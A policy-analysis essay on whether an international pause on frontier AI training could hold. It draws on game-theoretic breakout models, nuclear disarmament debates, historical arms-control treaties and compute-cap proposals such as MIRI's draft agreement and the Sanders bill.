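A cheat who starts at month 12 has twice the research capacity, but the window is still longer than six months because a country that started on the first day would also have sped up over its 12 months. With the same payoffs and monitoring cost as before, equals can sustain cooperation until month 12.4. If nine months is decisive, they can sustain it only until month 5.7, and if six months is decisive, they can't sustain it at all. If a cheat has to get all the way from 0 to 1, they can sustain it until month 22.8.

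The leader can cheat as well. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret programme by the leader, although the leader's compute is also growing. If that growth shortens the response time and a 12-month lead is decisive, the date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4 in this case too.

A stronger leader can make the agreement less stable. If the leader expected to win 55% of control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and have more reason to break out. The date would come earlier, at month 10.8. If the leader expected 45%, it would come later, at month 25.7. The agreement is shorter when the follower has more research capacity and longer when the follower has better prospects in an open race. The model treats these two factors separately, even though they would probably go together.

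Lower monitoring costs matter most when the countries have nearly equal compute. Halving the cost would let them manage with a window of 3.45 months. They could then begin an agreement even if the follower had as much compute as the leader, which they could not do at the original cost.

### How much depends on chosen numbers

Gan had no evidence for the values of survival and control and describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative. The necessary window rises in proportion to the cost of monitoring, so above a cost of about 47 the agreement fails on the first day, and at 13.5 it doesn't fail at any point where the game applies. Nobody knows where the real cost lies in that range, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it appears in every version of the model that starts with a window.

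The model also holds the cost and quality of inspection fixed throughout the pause. It therefore cannot test the third premise, that inspection improves too slowly, but it can show how much improvement would be enough. In the main example, cooperation would still be supportable at month 24 if monitoring cost 22.5 per unit instead of 27, a fall of 17% in two years. This seems possible, since new inspection methods often get cheaper with practice. Between near equals, inspection would have to improve faster.

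In the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the agreement says. It doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, which is about how fast OpenAI's computing power grew in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The world's total roughly tripled in 2025. The capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If compute triples each year instead, the last supportable date under the equal-rivals formula moves from month 12.4 to about month 15.

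Those figures come from years without a pause, and a ban on frontier training might reduce the incentive to buy chips. AI Futures Project calls compute that builds up unused under an international agreement "dry tinder". If the agreement stopped compute from growing, the window would stay as long as it was on the first day, and nothing in the model would weaken the pause. However, the model omits leaks of better training methods. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, and each doubling had the same effect as doubling the number of chips, cooperation between equals would fail at about month 22 even with no new chips.

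Deterrence in this model also leaves a lot of danger, because at the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter a breakout, a country that tried one would succeed 68% of the time. It doesn't try because the average result is no better than complying. A government less sure of its rival's calculations might insist on stopping a breakout nine times out of ten. On the first day, that would take 0.19 findings per month, about three and a half times the most that either country will pay for. That maximum gives inspectors only a 49% chance of finding a breach in time.

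A more basic objection concerns the definition of a successful breakout, under which the follower wins 3.2 as soon as it passes the frozen leader. Suppose the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. Once the follower overtakes, it has nobody ahead to copy and continues at its own slow pace. The leader restarts with three years of accumulated compute and still reaches 1 first, at month 39.6. If the prize goes to whoever gets there first, the follower's breakout fails, and it has no real temptation to cheat in the main example. The result therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can use it for military or political advantage before its rival recovers. The objection is much weaker between near equals, because an overtaken leader could not rely on regaining the lead later.

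Some of the simplifications make agreement look too easy. Findings are always true, so no country restarts because of a false alarm. The model also leaves out discounting and the chance of a catastrophe before the game ends, both of which would make late detection a weaker deterrent. In the simulations where long pauses greatly improve safety, the first country to reach 1 also ends the danger from the other's systems, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. With the same pause, the chance is 79% if the second country's programme stays dangerous until it is finished.

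Other simplifications make agreement look harder than it would be. In the model, each review date is a separate game with no later rounds, so countries cannot act to protect a record of cooperation, as they could in a repeated game. They also cannot renegotiate the terms.

### Why a restart date helps

In the main example, the pause is due to end at month 36. A follower that breaks out at month 31.8 needs 4.2 months to catch up, which is all the time left in the pause. A follower that breaks out later cannot overtake the leader before the leader restarts on schedule, whether or not inspectors notice the breakout. The dangerous part of the pause therefore runs from month 18.9 to month 31.8.

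Gan mentions an earlier restart as one way to protect the agreement. At month 18.9, catch-up takes 6.89 months, so if the pause were due to end before about month 25.8, too little time would remain for a breakout at any date after month 18.9, and the dangerous period would disappear. But shorter pauses remove less risk. In the simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% after a 24-month pause and 2.3% after a 36-month one.

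A known end date, which can make cooperation break down in a simple repeated game, helps here because it limits how long the leader stops advancing. But a follower that cheated in the last few months would enter the renewed race closer to the leader than if it had complied, and the model assigns no value to that gain. The leader might also resume before the end date.

This protection depends on development actually restarting. If a fixed term like the one Finke recommends ended before the conditions for safe development were met, the leader would remain paused and the follower's breakout would again have time to succeed. A country could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance to a short extension with a new end date, but each extension would begin with more compute available than the last.

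### Why an agreement may also have an opening date

The payoffs in the main example assume a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. Gan presents this as the risk that governments perceive, and it is far below the risk in the scenario on which the model is based. AI Futures Project uses an illustrative 75% chance of AI takeover for full-speed development. The model's simulations give an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 2.3% if both keep to a 36-month pause.

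Such a large difference can weaken the agreement, because deterrence depends on the leader's willingness to restart after it discovers a breach. In the main example, restarting recovers a half share of control worth 2. The leader has a 60% chance of surviving to use it, so its expected value is 1.2. The leader spends 0.6 on extra development and loses 0.2 from the extra risk to survival, so restarting is worthwhile. With an 80% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of the same share falls to 0.4, less than the cost of development alone. The leader would rather go on waiting, so no amount of monitoring will deter the follower.

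As safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, the leader's threat to restart becomes believable, which happens after 6.1 months in the simulations. Meanwhile, the window continues to shrink. At the main example's monitoring cost, cooperation can be supported from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The leader could try pausing alone for the first six months, since the follower would need 12 months to overtake it, but a follower that kept advancing would have closed part of the gap by the time an agreement became possible.

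Lower risk causes a different problem. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a race carries 28%. The leader's threat to restart is then believable from the first day. But avoiding a race is worth much less, so the countries will pay for less monitoring. They can sustain cooperation only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

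## Whether a shared ability to break out steadies an agreement

Chips and training methods would usually accumulate on both sides during a pause, so as one country became able to break out faster, its rival would become able to respond faster too. If neither expected to win the resulting race, this shared ability might deter both from starting it. Gan's finding that equal rivals could sustain a pause for only about a year does not settle whether deterrence would work, because inspectors in that model would probably miss a breach until it was too late.

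Nuclear strategists have argued since 1946 over a similar question, whether nuclear powers that dismantled their weapons would stay disarmed or race to rearm when all of them could rebuild. Each would keep some latent capability, the ability to quickly build a forbidden thing it doesn't have, because its engineers would still know how to make the weapons.

### Schell's case for deterrence without weapons

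The American writer Jonathan Schell argued in his 1984 book *The Abolition* that countries could enforce nuclear disarmament by threatening to rebuild their weapons. He thought disarmament plans had failed because they seemed to need a world government to enforce them, and almost nobody wanted one. Under his plan, if one country broke the agreement, the others would rearm too, and the cheat would end up in the same balance of terror as before. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint", Schell wrote, in a passage quoted in Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010).

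In addition to shared knowledge, Schell wanted a treaty that would let countries maintain preparations for making weapons, at a level of readiness the treaty defined. Countries would have to protect these preparations well enough to survive any first strike. He also favoured openly developed defences against missiles and aircraft, because a cheat could secretly assemble only a small, untested force, which such defences might stop.

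The main benefit would be giving governments time to recognise a false alarm or settle a dispute. In a review also called *The Abolition*, McFarlane (1984) explains that a missile with its warhead attached is moments from use, whereas a dismantled arsenal is months or years away.

Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to Britain's defence ministry, complained in The New York Review of Books in June 1984 that Schell had not explained how countries would preserve the stalemate. A reader wrote to the magazine that Zuckerman had ignored the book's main argument, and that Schell hoped countries could rearm in about a month. Zuckerman replied that no country could do this after getting rid of everything it had.

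American officials had proposed something similar in 1946. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an international authority would have run the world's nuclear plants. It could not have stopped a government from seizing the plants on its own soil, so the report proposed spreading them among the major powers. Any government that seized its plants would know the others could seize theirs. The balance would have been deliberate, whereas in an AI pause it would depend on how many chips each country happened to own.

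Schell later acknowledged how much his plan relied on the threat to rearm. In *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that if a great power such as Russia broke the ban, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms themselves.

### Schelling's nervous world

The economist Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on game theory, agreed that nobody could abolish latent capability. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) argued that the useful question about any country is how many nuclear weapons it could produce and by what date. But he expected this shared ability to make crises more dangerous.

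Schelling concluded that in a world without nuclear weapons, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". If a major war broke out or looked likely, each government would have to assume that its enemies would start rebuilding their weapons, so it would start too. The first to finish would have a few bombs while its enemy had none. It could bomb the enemy's weapons plants, demand that inspectors be let in to dismantle them, or attack the enemy's leaders and demand surrender, and it could describe any of these as self-defence. Governments would foresee this in peacetime, so they would keep rebuilding plans ready for immediate use and prepare to strike each other's plants.

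Ford collects further objections. The strategist Herman Kahn pointed out that a few hidden bombs hardly matter between countries with large arsenals, but could matter enormously if nobody else has any. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, thought countries would worry constantly about falling behind in how fast they could rearm. Dismantled weapons are also easier to attack. An enemy must find and sink a submarine to remove a missile it carries, but might need to destroy only a warhead store, an assembly plant or the transport between them to stop a country from rebuilding that missile.

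In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replies that Schelling overestimates what a few bombs can achieve. They can destroy cities, but destroying cities has not won wars, and a few bombs are poor at defeating armies. Governments would have disarmed only if they already believed this, and they would have prepared a conventional military response to cheating. Bollfrass accepts that they would also have plans to rearm, but expects them to weigh the drawbacks before carrying them out.

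Schelling himself mentioned that the two sides might avoid the race by agreeing to rearm together, up to small arsenals open to inspection. Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings (2012), wanted an abolition treaty to include clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. An AI pause could have similar rules, which might let the injured country train a system as strong as the defector's but no stronger, so that it could respond to a breach without entering an unlimited race.

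### What their disagreement turns on

Schell imagined a race to rebuild in which everyone finishes at about the same time, while Schelling imagined one in which somebody finishes first and exploits the lead. Schell's version is more likely if countries can rebuild at similar speeds, detect a breach quickly, and gain no decisive advantage from finishing first. Under an AI pause, only some kinds of breakout would meet these conditions.

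Schell's argument is strongest for secret breakouts. The hidden cluster in the earlier example needed 290 days for a run that two million declared chips could finish in 1.4 days. After three years of better algorithms, the times would be 36 days and about four hours. The responding country can use all its declared chips, so growth in declared chips helps it more than it helps the cheater. Even if inspectors found the secret run on its last day, the other country could in principle match it within days.

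In practice, the other side would need to be ready to respond. If gathering data and preparing software took 120 days, as assumed earlier, the cheat would have a lead of about four months. Preparing in advance would shorten this lead, but could look like a breakout. Schell proposed that the treaty permit a defined level of readiness on both sides. For AI, this might mean a training system that both governments could inspect and that neither could start without the other noticing.

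An open withdrawal is harder to deter if the countries have unequal stocks of chips. Suppose the United States has five times as many chips as China. A training run that took the United States 18 days would take China 90, so China could not credibly threaten to match an American breakout. If both stocks grew at the same percentage rate, that ratio would never change. The weaker country might threaten something else, such as an attack on data centres, but the agreement would then no longer rest on a shared ability to train.

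Detection also depends on whether governments want to find a breach. Ford cites David Kay, a former weapons inspector, who noted that Allied inspectors had ignored evidence of German violations after the First World War. Officials sometimes avoid finding violations because they would then have to act. If confirming a violation meant restarting an AI race, a government might demand more evidence while the defector kept training its models.

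### The delay remains when both sides speed up

Equal growth does not cancel out a defector's head start. Suppose two countries each have two million H100-equivalents, as in the earlier example. Each could train the larger forbidden system in about 145 days at the start of the pause and in 18 days three years later. The table shows how much of its own training run the responding country has completed when the defector finishes.

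| Delay before the other country starts | Completed at the start of the pause | Completed three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | 94% |
| 14 days | 90% | 22% |
| 30 days | 79% | 0% |

With a 30-day delay, the defector finishes 30 days before its rival in both years. Early in the pause, the rival has done most of its work by the time the defector finishes and may have partly trained models it can use, but three years later it has not started by that point. Growth on both sides therefore preserves deterrence only if detection and restarting also get faster, or if a month's lead matters little.

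### Chips that report and chips that refuse

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement that might affect this delay. Both would use flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology that puts a tamper-resistant processor on each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had been doing or stop it from running forbidden work. Governments would first need a design they all trusted, and would have to control existing chips by other means.

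In an agreement based on verification, the special processor reports how a chip is used but does not restrict it. Either country could therefore leave suddenly, but the first to leave would gain little because its rival could follow just as quickly. An agreement based on rules is harder to leave because the chips block forbidden work. But if one country secretly finds a way round the restriction, it can train freely while its rival's chips remain locked, and the rival may need a long time to unlock them. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, even though it leaves a large overhang available to both sides.

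They support this with a small model. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each country. Winning a race safely is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, the agreement is stable when:

U × (1 − p) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as leaving first gives a country less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep the chance of winning below that level.

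| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Agreement holds if the first to leave wins less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 89% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, each country would rather race even with no head start. At the other extreme, if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/U, leaving is not worthwhile even for a country certain to win. For a prize worth U = 1.5, this limit is one third. Aarne and Petrie print the limit as 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U.

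Inequality between the countries makes agreement harder here too. If the leading country had an 80% chance of winning a race and winning were worth 1.5, it would stay in the agreement only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17%. The country behind could make cooperation more valuable to the leader by offering concessions.

As in the earlier games, overhang can raise both the first mover's chance of winning, w, and the danger of a race, p. Aarne and Petrie note that the greater danger of a race might make a verification agreement more stable, because if the agreement collapsed, both countries could turn all their unrestricted chips to dangerous work at once.

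The model's most doubtful assumption, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%, because a defector that lost would still have something left.

### When a lead of weeks might decide

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where even a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage. In those cases, restricted chips would be safer than chips that only report. But they think that with nearly real-time verification, a defector would have to complete its decisive action within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025.

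The defector's head start would be a matter of hours only if its rival responded as quickly as it detected the breach. A government might learn of a breach within a day and still need two weeks to confirm it, decide what to do, take chips away from customers and start training. The defector would then have a 15-day head start. If its new system made AI research ten times as fast, it could do about five months of ordinary research in that time. It might also use the system to attack its rival's computers, much as a country might bomb weapons plants before they could finish their work.

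If a lead of about two weeks could be decisive, an agreement based on verification would be much weaker than Aarne and Petrie suggest. Restricted chips would help if removing the restriction took months of work on individual machines, but they would make matters worse if the defector found a software flaw that unlocked all its chips at once. In either kind of agreement, a government would give a defector less time to exploit if it practised its response and decided in advance who could order it.

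Nobody knows whether a lead of weeks would be decisive. Such a lead would matter less if a new system needs months of testing before anyone can rely on it, or if new capabilities spread quickly, and more if AI systems can do most of the research on their successors. A lead of weeks might be unimportant when a pause begins but become critical as chips accumulate and existing models get better at research.

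### The naval treaties

Three earlier agreements limited weapons while leaving countries with the means to build, test or deploy more. The oldest is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building most new battleships for ten years and to limit their total tonnage. Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

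While the treaties limited the number of ships, aircraft improved greatly, which made carriers far more useful. Engineers also learned to fit more fighting power into ships of a permitted weight. Britain exploited a loophole, and Italy understated the weight of its ships. The largest unused capacity was in American industry, and for years the United States did not build all the ships the treaties allowed.

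Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty, after the other powers had refused to accept it as an equal. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States had already signed a replacement that let them build larger ships if Japan did. They had plenty of warning, but battleships take years to build. The United States and Japan each began building a new class of battleship in late 1937 and completed the first ships in 1941.

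While looking for historical examples of overhang, Jeffrey Heninger examined figures for the total tonnage of national navies from 1865 to 2011, but decided he could not trust them. They mix warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places they seem wrong by a factor of ten. The figures seem to show the US Navy catching up after the years of restraint, with its tonnage rising from about 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Italy's navy may show something similar, but those of the other great powers do not. Even if the figures were accurate, they might mainly show that countries build more ships during wars.

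Politics explains Japan's exit better than accumulated capacity does. Japanese naval leaders resented the unequal ratio, and the government wanted a free hand in Asia after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan also had less spare industrial capacity than the United States, the country it feared most. When Congress voted in 1940 to expand the American fleet by about 70%, Japanese planners concluded that their relative strength would soon peak. The prospect of America using its latent capability gave them a reason to attack in 1941, before the new ships were ready, instead of deterring them. Powell's declining state faces the same danger, which arose in this case because the two countries' capacities were so unequal.

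### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no treaty and no inspections. Their laboratories kept designing warheads, so each side accumulated untested designs. The formal commitments also weakened when President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

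On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about nine weeks, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. A series of that size needed substantial preparation, which Western governments had not detected in time to respond before the tests began.

The United States answered with an underground test on 15 September, but its large series of atmospheric tests did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. By then, the Soviet series had been over for more than five months. Both countries had experienced scientists, stocks of nuclear material and places to test, but the Soviet Union had prepared them for use. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists and laboratories on standby for tests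 that might never happen. He ruled out another moratorium without inspections.

The Soviet Union had more to gain from a large test series in 1961 than in 1958 because it had accumulated untested designs. But the timing followed the crisis over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the wall on 13 August. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that when Premier Khrushchev told weapons scientists in July that testing would resume, he sent Khrushchev a note warning that this would help the United States more. A political decision, rather than the accumulated designs, seems to have started the breakout.

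The Soviet Union did not gain a decisive lead. The United States still had a much larger arsenal, and in 1963 both countries and Britain signed the partial test ban. Before approving it, the US Senate sought assurances that the country would maintain its laboratories and its ability to resume atmospheric testing. Schell later proposed an agreement that would permit a similar kind of readiness.

### New START and the warheads in storage

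*Reaching Zero*, published in The Nation shortly before the US and Russia signed New START in 2010, reported that the treaty would allow each country 1,550 warheads and 800 delivery vehicles. The warhead limit covered only deployed warheads. Both countries kept more warheads in storage, and both had missiles that could carry more warheads than were loaded on them. Ford describes the American reserve as a deliberate hedge. A 1994 policy called for reducing deployed forces while keeping enough warheads and launchers to reverse the reductions if relations worsened.

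The treaty therefore left a large breakout capacity in place for 15 years. Either country could load stored weapons onto bombers quickly, though adding warheads to missiles across a whole force would take months or years. Neither country used this capacity to break out while the treaty lasted. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty had already received the only extension its text allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Unlike the Iran deal, it ran its full term without either side formally withdrawing.

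Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. Those discussions made little headway. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin was still calling for negotiations to begin, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

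Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026) reports a claim by Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, that the treaty lapsed because the United States wanted to use its reserve capacity of stored warheads. If he were right, this would be the clearest of the three cases in which accumulated capacity ended an agreement. But he speaks for one side of the dispute, and both countries had held such reserves throughout the treaty's life. The American demand to include China points to another cause, the growth of an arsenal that the treaty did not cover. An AI pause between two governments could face the same problem if a third country kept adding chips.

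No rapid arms race had become public by late July. Gatilov acknowledged then that Washington had not announced an increase in warheads, but he said it had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

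This restraint fits Schell's argument, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Each country already had enough deployed weapons to devastate the other, including some on submarines that would survive a first strike, so loading more warheads first would have gained little. For this reason, Kahn had expected cheating to matter less when arsenals were large than when they were very small. An AI pause would be closer to Kahn's disarmed world if nobody had the forbidden system and the first to build it could use it before anyone else caught up.

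Three cases can show that accumulated capacity need not end an agreement quickly and that governments can leave for reasons that have little to do with it, but not how often capacity is the deciding factor. The political disputes might have mattered less if governments had had less to gain by leaving, and nobody can observe the breakouts that fear of a matching response prevented. None of the cases involved capacity that doubled every year on each side, and none gave the first to leave a permanent lead. The 1961 tests come closest to an AI breakout, because the Soviet Union prepared in secret and finished before the United States could respond in full. The United States had the larger arsenal but responded late because it had not kept a comparable series of tests ready.

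## Limits that tighten as algorithms improve

A fixed training cap allows more capable models every year if algorithms keep improving. Some proposals for a pause therefore include a cap that falls over time. Lowering the cap can keep legal training from gradually becoming dangerous, but it doesn't remove any chips, so it does little to slow anyone who violates the pause.

### From a magazine article to a draft agreement

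Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in TIME magazine in March 2023 that the previous week's open letter, which called for a six-month pause, asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling over the years to offset more efficient algorithms.

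Later that year, a draft treaty for a global compute cap put the idea into legal language. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Member countries would review the cap at least once a year, because dangerous systems would take less computing power to build as algorithms improved. A new international agency could adjust both limits, and could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

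MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, sets the same cap as the 2023 draft, 10²⁴ FLOP. Training methods had improved in between, so the same cap allowed more capable models. If efficiency tripled each year, 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2025 achieved as much as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP had two years earlier, and MIRI would have had to set its cap at about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to hold capability to the level of the 2023 draft.

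### What MIRI's agreement would limit

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be declared and kept in a monitored facility |

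The limit for existing models is lower because many of them already exceed the main cap. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but they could try to stop anyone from making them much stronger.

Before a monitored run, the developer would have to hand over its code and give inspectors access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so a new method in the code would be evidence of illegal research.

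Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, register them and bring them under monitoring. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, the agreement would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, ways of making them, and training spread across many locations. It would also restrict research on training methods that greatly increase capability or greatly reduce the compute needed. Researchers could still work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

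The agreement has no timetable for lowering its cap. A technical body would test new models and propose changes to the limits, and either the United States or China could veto any proposal. The head of that body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Members would review the whole agreement every three years.

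### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times MIRI's cap. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The department would also have to pursue international agreements to ban superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

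It is unclear whether anyone could lower the 10²⁵ FLOP limit during the pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline Sanders and Casar released about three weeks before the bill, gave no FLOP figure. If setting up the department took two years and efficiency doubled each year, a company could by then legally train a model that would have needed almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

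The bill also bans systems based on what they can do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes a list of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Nobody could develop or possess a system with any of these traits. Better algorithms do not loosen this kind of limit, because it applies no matter how little compute was used to train the system.

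A ban on capabilities is harder to apply in advance, because developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. MIRI would ideally limit capabilities too, but it uses FLOP for this reason. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors think today's models can already automate research, so by their own account the bill would ban systems already in use.

### The halving rule

As a precedent for its cap, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A kiloton measures the size of the explosion, so a better bomb design cannot fit a bigger explosion under the limit. FLOP measure what goes into training, so a better method can fit a more capable system under the same cap. To keep the capability of legal models constant, governments would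 have to set:

training cap = starting cap ÷ gain in algorithmic efficiency since the start

The cap must therefore halve each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. After an eightfold gain, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²³.

The limit on unregistered clusters has to fall as well. MIRI's agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, 16 of them would take about five years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. After an eightfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about seven months.

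Lowering only the training cap would make that seven-month run illegal, but inspectors would still not monitor the chips. To make the run take five years again, governments would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to two.

The next table applies the rule at different rates of progress. The last column shows when the cluster limit would fall to a third of an H100, roughly the capacity of a fast home computer.

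| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training cap after three years (FLOP) | Cluster limit after three years (H100-equivalents) | Cluster limit reaches a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 7.3 | After 15 years |
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10²³ | 2 | After 5.6 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 | After 3.5 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 0.07 | After 2.2 years |

At sixfold a year, the cap would fall within three years below 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins under MIRI's agreement.

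Governments would need to measure efficiency in training runs near the legal size limit. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help large runs much more than small ones. A cap based on gains in the largest runs would fall faster than necessary, and legal models would get worse.

### What tightening does to the temptation

A falling cap can widen the overhang that makes a pause tempting to break. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the cap starts at that level. Suppose also that a country has two million H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁸ FLOP in about five months. Algorithms then become eight times as efficient while the number of chips stays the same. The table measures a model's capability by the training FLOP it would have needed at the start of the pause.

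| | At the start | Later, fixed cap | Later, falling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| Best legal model | 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Best model the country could train in five months | 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Ratio between the two | 100 | 100 | 800 |

The overhang stays at two orders of magnitude under a fixed cap, because legal models improve along with the model a defector could train. A falling cap stops legal models from improving, so the overhang grows to 2.9 orders of magnitude and a defector would gain a larger lead over countries that had complied.

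A fixed cap avoids this, but it allows progress that the pause is meant to prevent. If a system that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of the pause is dangerous, a company could eventually train it within the cap as algorithms improve. Governments would be less tempted to leave the agreement, but it would no longer protect them from such systems.

The legal cap does not affect breakout time, which is how long a defector's chips take to perform a given training run. In the earlier example of a secret cluster of 10,000 chips, an eightfold gain in efficiency cut a training run from 290 days to 36. Lowering the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.25 × 10²³ would make the run cross the legal limit about two and a half days earlier, recovering about 1% of the lost time. The cluster would already be illegal under MIRI's agreement because its owner had not registered it.

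A lower cap can still slow a breakout indirectly by limiting research. Developers would get less practice with large training runs, have no stronger models they could legally use to help with their research, and miss some methods whose value becomes clear only at large scale.

### Fewer chips or slower research

Governments can lengthen breakout time directly by reducing the number of chips available to a defector or by slowing the improvement of algorithms. The table below compares these policies for a country that starts with two million H100-equivalents, enough to train a system needing 10²⁸ FLOP in 145 days. Unless a policy prevents it, algorithmic efficiency doubles every year and the number of chips doubles in three years.

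| Policy added to a falling cap | Chips after three years | Gain in efficiency | Training time after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 8 times | 9 days |
| Freeze the number of chips | 2 million | 8 times | 18 days |
| Halve the number of chips | 1 million | 8 times | 36 days |
| Cut the number of chips to an eighth | 250,000 | 8 times | 145 days |
| Slow research so that efficiency doubles every two years | 4 million | 2.8 times | 26 days |
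| Slow research and freeze chips | 2 million | 2.8 times | 51 days |
| Stop efficiency gains and freeze chips | 2 million | None | 145 days |

If a country limited only hardware to offset better algorithms, it would have to give up half its remaining chips every time algorithmic efficiency doubled. Those chips also run existing models for businesses and the public, so the cuts would become expensive.

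The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in March 2026, would limit hardware by stopping the construction of new data centres in the United States until Congress passed protections against the dangers of AI. A ban on construction alone would not necessarily freeze computing power, since owners of existing data centres could replace old chips with faster ones.

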